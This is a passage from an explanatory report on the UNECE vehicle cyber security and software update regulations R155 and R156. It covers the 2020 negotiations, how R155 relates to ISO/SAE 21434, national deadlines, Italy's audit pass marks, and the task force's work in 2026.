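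At GRVA's session of 10 to 14 February, Japan objected strongly, saying that the paragraphs set preconditions for type approvals that were not in line with the 1958 Agreement, and that they posed a risk to sovereignty. Under the Agreement, each country appoints its own approval authority, which decides whether a vehicle meets a regulation. If foreign authorities had to review its work first, they would gain some control over that decision. Russia took a similar position and added that distrust between authorities would take time and money. South Korea warned that the paragraphs could be misused. An authority might, for instance, raise objections to slow a competitor of its own country's carmakers.

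Sovereignty is also an argument for cross-checking. Because of mutual recognition, a careless authority in one country reduces other countries' control over the cars on their own roads, and cross-checking would restore some of that control.

Several participants offered alternatives, which GlobalAutoRegs sets out in its extracts from the session report:

- France wanted to delete the cross-check and define requirements for technical services instead.
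- Russia wanted any rules on the competence of technical services to go into Schedule 2 of the 1958 Agreement. It also proposed using DETA, UNECE's database for exchanging approval documents, and letting the task force learn from completed approvals and suggest amendments.
- CEN, the European standards body, suggested a procedure based on "common criteria", an approach to evaluating the security of IT products. The task force's co-chair said that it was not complete.
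- The Commission submitted a compromise during the session, which Russia said was not enough.

OICA said the paragraphs made major changes to the type approval procedure and risked major delay, which was its main worry. Carmakers plan factories and launches around approval dates, so an open-ended review by other countries could be expensive. OICA also had a good point about procedure, because the 2019 trials had supported the earlier draft but could not have tested a procedure that Germany and the Commission proposed only in January 2020.

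GRVA agreed that countries would not have to recognise one another's CSMS and software update management certificates. If Germany's KBA had certified a manufacturer's CSMS, the Dutch authority, RDW, could still insist on its own assessment before approving one of that manufacturer's cars. But once KBA had approved a car, the Netherlands would have to accept that approval, so countries would still have to accept cars approved by a lenient authority.

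A small working group continued the discussion before GRVA met again on 3 and 4 March. The Commission brought a new proposal and then revised it, but there was still no consensus on what had become paragraphs 5.3.1 to 5.3.4. GRVA agreed on principles for further work before June. It then adopted the draft without those four paragraphs and asked the secretariat to send it to WP.29.

The settlement came in document WP.29/2020/97. GlobalAutoRegs' document list names its sponsors as the Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, Spain and the UK, so both sides of the February dispute supported it. The site describes it as an agreement to resolve concerns about "peer review" of cyber security approvals. It replaced the missing paragraphs with what are now 5.3.1 to 5.3.7:

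| Position in early 2020 | What paragraph 5.3 now provides |
|---|---|
| Germany and the Commission wanted authorities to check one another's assessments | Before its first approval, an authority shares its methods and criteria, and others can comment |
| Japan and Russia opposed outside preconditions for approvals | No other authority has to consent to an individual approval, but authorities can study it afterwards |
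| France wanted requirements for technical services | Authorities and technical services need staff with cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment |
| Russia wanted to use DETA | Authorities upload both their methods and their approvals to DETA |
| OICA feared major delay | The 14-day notice applies only to the first approval under a given set of methods |

Under the compromise, the advance check covers the authority's general method instead of each manufacturer. An authority uploads each approval, with supporting documents, within 14 days of granting it. If another country disagrees with the result, the two use the 1958 Agreement's existing procedures for settling differences, with help from GRVA.

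Japan and Russia accepted some outside influence, since GRVA can agree on a common interpretation that every authority must follow. But paragraph 5.3 sets no deadline for GRVA to do so, and leaves unclear whether an authority can keep approving vehicles in the meantime. A serious disagreement about methods could still cause the kind of delay OICA feared.

### The vote of 24 June 2020

WP.29 voted on the cyber security regulation together with the eight-party text and a Commission amendment on the extension, expiry and withdrawal of approvals. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 42 of the 43 contracting parties present voted in favour and one abstained. The vote on the software update regulation had the same result.

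## How do the regulations relate to ISO/SAE 21434, and how have they worked in use?

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard closest to R155, was still a draft when WP.29 voted in June 2020. ISO and SAE International published it in August 2021, seven months after R155 entered into force. The standard sets requirements for managing cyber risk in a vehicle's electronics, from the first concept to decommissioning. It is voluntary, and ISO (2021) describes it as technology-agnostic, so companies choose their own tools.

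The core method of ISO/SAE 21434 is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *When 21434 and R155 ATT&CK* (Mackay, 2021) outlines the process for General Motors. Engineers collect the attributes of a component, identify the paths someone could use to attack it, rate the risk, and then assign security goals and controls.

### How the standard and R155 developed together

An ISO subcommittee and an SAE committee wrote the standard jointly, according to ISO/SAE International's *ISO/SAE 21434* (2021). It replaced SAE J3061, a 2016 guideline. The two committees had a full draft by December 2019, so they probably did most of the work during the task force's first three years. Voting on the final draft ran from 12 May to 7 July 2021, according to ISO/SAE International's *ISO/SAE FDIS 21434* (2021).

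The standard's drafters and the task force had members in common. ISO and SAE attended the task force, and Japan co-chaired it and ran the secretariat of the ISO subcommittee. In December 2019, ISO and SAE submitted their draft standard for GRVA's February 2020 session (listed by GlobalAutoRegs as GRVA-05-02). In January 2020, they gave the task force a paper on consistency between the standard and the draft regulation (TFCS-17-15).

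WP.29 did not require manufacturers to follow ISO/SAE 21434 in R155. UNECE's text mentions the standard only in a footnote, alongside two safety standards, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. Following it is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for approval. One likely reason is that ISO and SAE were still changing the standard at the time, so WP.29 could hardly require conformity with it.

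### The interpretation documents

The group wrote a separate interpretation document to help authorities and manufacturers apply R155, and this document links the regulation to the standard in detail. Kawana described its contents in slides for SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving. The document explains the requirements in paragraphs 5 and 7 and gives examples of evidence that a manufacturer "could" provide. An annex links these requirements to requirements in the standard. The document presents the standard as a possible source of evidence, not as a condition of approval. In March 2021 Mackay called the standard "a safe attestation option".

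In September 2020, GRVA discussed whether it needed this guidance before R155 entered into force. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2020), it agreed that the regulation "stands on its own" but that people new to cyber security could benefit from the document immediately. WP.29 endorsed the guidance that November and later formally adopted it as WP.29/2021/59, along with a companion document for R156 (WP.29/2021/60).

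The first version cited a draft of the standard, so it soon needed correcting. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that CLEPA proposed new references in January 2022, and WP.29 adopted an updated document that June. A 2023 revision took account of ISO/PAS 5112, a set of guidelines for auditing a CSMS. Those guidelines base elements of the CSMS on ISO/SAE 21434, according to BSI's *Road vehicles guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*. An auditor who follows them will therefore judge a manufacturer partly by the standard, although R155 does not require manufacturers to use it.

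According to VCA, the closest standard to R156 is ISO 24089, on software update engineering. It is also voluntary. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), a study of cyber risks and regulation in connected vehicles, lists no legal sanctions for ignoring either standard. Under R155 and R156, by contrast, an authority can keep a vehicle off the market by refusing to approve it.

### What R155 adds to the standard

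Intertek's *Threats and mitigations to consider* (2022) concluded that conformity with ISO/SAE 21434 covers most of R155's CSMS requirements. Intertek is a testing company with a commercial interest in the subject, but other sources also find a close match. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026) describes Clause 8 of the standard as covering vulnerability monitoring and handling. VCA refers to Clause 7 for suppliers, and slides from SIP-adus (2021) link section 9.5.2 to the vehicle's own defences.

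| R155 requirement | Counterpart in ISO/SAE 21434 | What R155 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks and vulnerabilities (7.2.2.2(g)) | Clause 8: monitoring, event evaluation, vulnerability analysis and vulnerability management | A report to the authority at least once a year |
| Management of dependencies on contracted suppliers (7.2.2.5) | Clause 7: agreements that divide responsibilities between companies | Checks by the authority on how the manufacturer manages supplier risks |
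| Measures in the vehicle to detect and prevent attacks (7.3.7) | Section 9.5.2: security requirements, with prevention and detection as examples | Detection and prevention are compulsory for every vehicle type |

The difference in the last row affects the design of the car. A company following the standard could decide that a particular risk does not justify a detection system, but R155 requires detection measures for every approved type. R155 also has the binding threat list in Annex 5, whereas the standard gives a company a method for finding its own threats.

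### When the rules became mandatory

Carmakers have to comply with a UN Regulation only once a country requires approval under it, and each country decides when to do so. Great Britain required it about four years after the EU and Japan, although the UK had co-chaired the task force from the start.

| | New vehicle types | New vehicles of existing types |
|---|---|---|
| EU, R155 | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
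| EU, R156, if updates affect approved features after registration | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2026 |
| EU, R156, other vehicles | 7 July 2024 | |
| Japan, vehicles with over-the-air updates | 1 July 2022 | 1 July 2024 |
| Japan, vehicles without them | 1 January 2024 | 1 May 2026 (as planned in 2020) |
| Great Britain, R155 and R156 | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |

The EU dates, which come from VCA, apply to vehicles built in unlimited numbers. Small-series manufacturers had longer. The EU's R155 dates cover cars, vans, lorries and buses. Medam reads EU law as making R155 approval optional for trailers. For motorcycles and other Category L vehicles, the EU requirement extends to existing types on 11 June 2029, 18 months after it starts for new types.

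Japan's dates come from the plan its transport ministry, MLIT (2020), made five months after WP.29's vote. Zastrow noted that Japan had already applied the rules in 2020 to vehicles with automated driving at level 3 or above. Importers of new types with over-the-air updates had until July 2023. In August 2026, MLIT postponed the last stage, which applies the cyber security and software update requirements to models already in production, from 1 September to 1 November. It did so because an earthquake in Kumamoto had disrupted suppliers, and carmakers could not finish vehicles that customers had already ordered before the rules changed. According to MLIT, motorcycles follow in July 2029 for new models and July 2031 for existing ones.

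The British government had proposed 1 February 2026 for new types. According to the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025), 13 of the 30 respondents to its consultation agreed with that date and eight disagreed. For all complete vehicles, the government had proposed a date a year later, which seven respondents supported and ten opposed. Companies seeking their first approval said the timetable was too tight, and respondents worried about the workload at VCA, which also had to approve existing models under another British deadline. In September 2025 the government postponed both dates by four months.

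"Completed" vehicles are those that a second company finishes, such as a lorry chassis that a bodybuilder fits with a cargo box. They have until 1 June 2028 to comply with R155 and 7 July 2029 to comply with R156. Special purpose vehicles, such as ambulances, have until 7 July 2029 for both. The government exempted small series and individually approved vehicles, for which most respondents thought the risks were small and the costs too high. The law came into force on 13 November 2025, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

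### Why there is no global technical regulation

After June 2020 the group still had to produce the version for the 1998 Agreement that the American expert had requested. It wrote recommendations instead of a global technical regulation. The British co-chair explained the choice at GRVA's 11th session, in autumn 2021, saying that acceptance criteria were hard to define because they would depend on how a vehicle was equipped. The session report is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2021).

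This is a bigger problem under the 1998 Agreement than under type approval. In the United States, no authority decides before sale whether a car's protections are good enough, so a rule would need criteria that a manufacturer could apply itself. SIP-adus's slides attribute the choice of recommendations "mainly" to the American agency NHTSA.

At the same session, the United States wanted to keep the text within GRVA for now. The European Commission asked why it should not go to WP.29, and the group's secretary said some elements were missing. GRVA adopted a revised version in January 2022 with support from China, Italy and the United States. WP.29 endorsed it that June as WP.29/2022/60, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022). Countries can adapt the recommendations to their own systems but do not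 have to apply them.

GRVA still wanted a binding text, and in January 2023 it "expressed its hope" for a global technical regulation on the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). By 2026 it was reviewing the cyber security and software provisions of a planned global technical regulation on automated driving. That regulation could make some requirements binding in countries that adopt it.

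### Pass marks and checklists

China, which had begun writing a national standard based on R155, also found that the regulation lacked pass/fail criteria, as its expert told GRVA in May 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Vehicle Cyber Security* (2022). China also could not take part in the peer review under paragraph 5.3 because it had no access to the DETA database. The American expert suggested developing the 1998 recommendations further if necessary, and GRVA arranged a workshop for parties to both agreements.

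Authorities applying R155 can set pass marks of their own. Italy's transport ministry did so in its *Methods and criteria* of July 2022. Its auditors score each item on a checklist as 0, 1 or 2 and calculate the average:

- A CSMS passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros.
- With an average from 1.4 up to 1.7 and no zeros, the manufacturer must make corrections and undergo another audit.
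- A lower average, or a single zero, means failure.

If there were ten items, a manufacturer with seven 2s and three 1s would just pass, while one with nine 2s and a zero would fail despite its higher average. The scoring for a vehicle type has no middle band, and the vehicle must also pass physical tests. The ministry allows at most 21 days for a full CSMS audit, including five days on site. Its cyber security experts need at least 40 hours of training on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434.

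This gives manufacturers a clear threshold, but auditors still have to judge whether a piece of evidence deserves a 1 or a 2.

The workshop that China's request prompted concluded that R155's main impact came from its requirements for threat analysis and risk assessment, and that Annex 5 should not become "the primary focus or the checklist", because this could make the requirements less effective. Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory presented these conclusions to GRVA in September 2022, in a report that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reproduces. A manufacturer that only works through the listed threats may miss one that is specific to its own design. Yet R155 gives manufacturers a reason to concentrate on the list, because an authority must refuse approval if they overlook a listed threat but may never notice if they overlook an unlisted one.

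Japan also organised workshops for authorities already applying R155. Their questions and answers led to changes in the interpretation document. By May 2024, GRVA had received a report of the 17th workshop on the two regulations.

### Certificates from another authority

One of those changes concerned manufacturers that get their CSMS certificate from one authority and their vehicle approval from another. In 2023 France proposed guidance to clarify that countries could recognise each other's certificates but did not have to, and WP.29 adopted it that June. Italy lets a manufacturer submit a foreign certificate to supplement its own documents.

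Germany later reported a case in which such a split had caused problems with assessment and enforcement. If a manufacturer's monitoring is poor, for example, the authority that approved the car may have to rely on a different authority to withdraw the certificate. In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to issue the certificate and the approval, under both R155 and R156 (GRVA-25-07).

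A paper that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists under the UK's name, dated two weeks before the joint proposal, argues against this. A management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so a company that uses several approval authorities would need a certificate from each. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the common standards for quality and environmental management, have no such rule. The paper suggested keeping recognition voluntary and improving how authorities exchange information.

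### What recent studies found

Research from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on R155's burdens and gaps than on its effect on attacks. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the two certification stages as a heavy burden on manufacturers and suppliers. A detailed risk assessment has to consider the exact chips, software versions, interfaces and internal connections behind each function, and R155 requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current. The paper proposes a way to automate this work, so its authors had a reason to stress the burden.

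Medam examined devices that connect to a car but are not part of its approval, such as chargers, phone apps and plug-in trackers. Many of these may fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to public cyber security bodies. Medam found no provision that obliges a device maker to tell the vehicle manufacturer about a flaw, and the only defined two-way route is a contract between them.

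R155 partly covers this problem. Annex 5 lists dongles in a car's diagnostic port as a threat, so the carmaker must plan for them but may have no contract with the dongle's maker. That maker can even be hard to find. Wen and colleagues, whose study Medam cites, found no contact for the makers of 30 of 77 dongles on the American market.

Of the 75 products that Medam classified, three fell outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and compulsory R155 approval. Under another reading of EU law, 25 did. The two readings differ on whether a device counts as a vehicle component merely because it could be approved as one under a different UN regulation. Medam relied on legal texts and public records, which show gaps in responsibility but not how often attackers exploit them.

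### The group's work in 2026

The group's 38th session took place in London from 29 June to 1 July 2026. Much of its current work concerns vehicles and companies that do not fit R155's model of one manufacturer responsible for one finished car.

The group's work on vehicles built in stages is the most advanced. If a converter turns an approved van into a motor caravan, its new electronics could open a route into the van's systems, but a full reassessment each time a fridge is added would be excessive. The group's draft (GRVA-25-31) would exempt equipment with negligible cyber risk that connects only through an approved interface. It would also exempt unmodified domestic, business or industrial equipment that connects only for power and meets the applicable cyber security rules. Under a companion text, converters would seek a new approval unless clear evidence shows that the original remains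 valid. In June the group agreed to send the amendments to GRVA for September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

The UK has also proposed approval for components and separate technical units, which are devices that an authority can approve on their own. This could help suppliers that now have to answer each carmaker's security questions separately. Japan asked whether the same authority would have to approve both the device and its installation, and how long the maker would have to support it. After a long discussion in June, the UK agreed to draft a proposal for components only. In its domestic consultation the year before, 14 respondents had agreed that such parts should not need R155 approval, and six had disagreed.

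A proposal from May 2026 (GRVA-25-30) would extend RXSWIN provisions to 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane keeping. Manufacturers could also seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road, and could extend an approval for updates after production ends. The group removed R155 from the list in June and gave reviewers until 31 July to address their concerns.

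R155's drafters did not cover the risks of remote operation. A company running a fleet of automated vehicles may be able to end automated driving remotely, so an attacker who broke into its control room could send commands to the vehicles. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer. The UK proposed adding these risks to Annex 5 and having manufacturers tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. The group decided in June that the proposal needed more work.

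In its paper of 21 May 2026 (GRVA-25-48), Germany reopened the question of duties after production ends and also asked what happens when a manufacturer goes out of business. Nobody is then left to monitor for attacks, supply updates or renew the certificate, and an authority cannot solve this by withdrawing the approval of cars that people already own.

The group's mandate was due to expire in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA* (2026) summarises draft terms of reference that would extend it to November 2029. They cover most of these subjects and add a possible classification of software updates made after registration.
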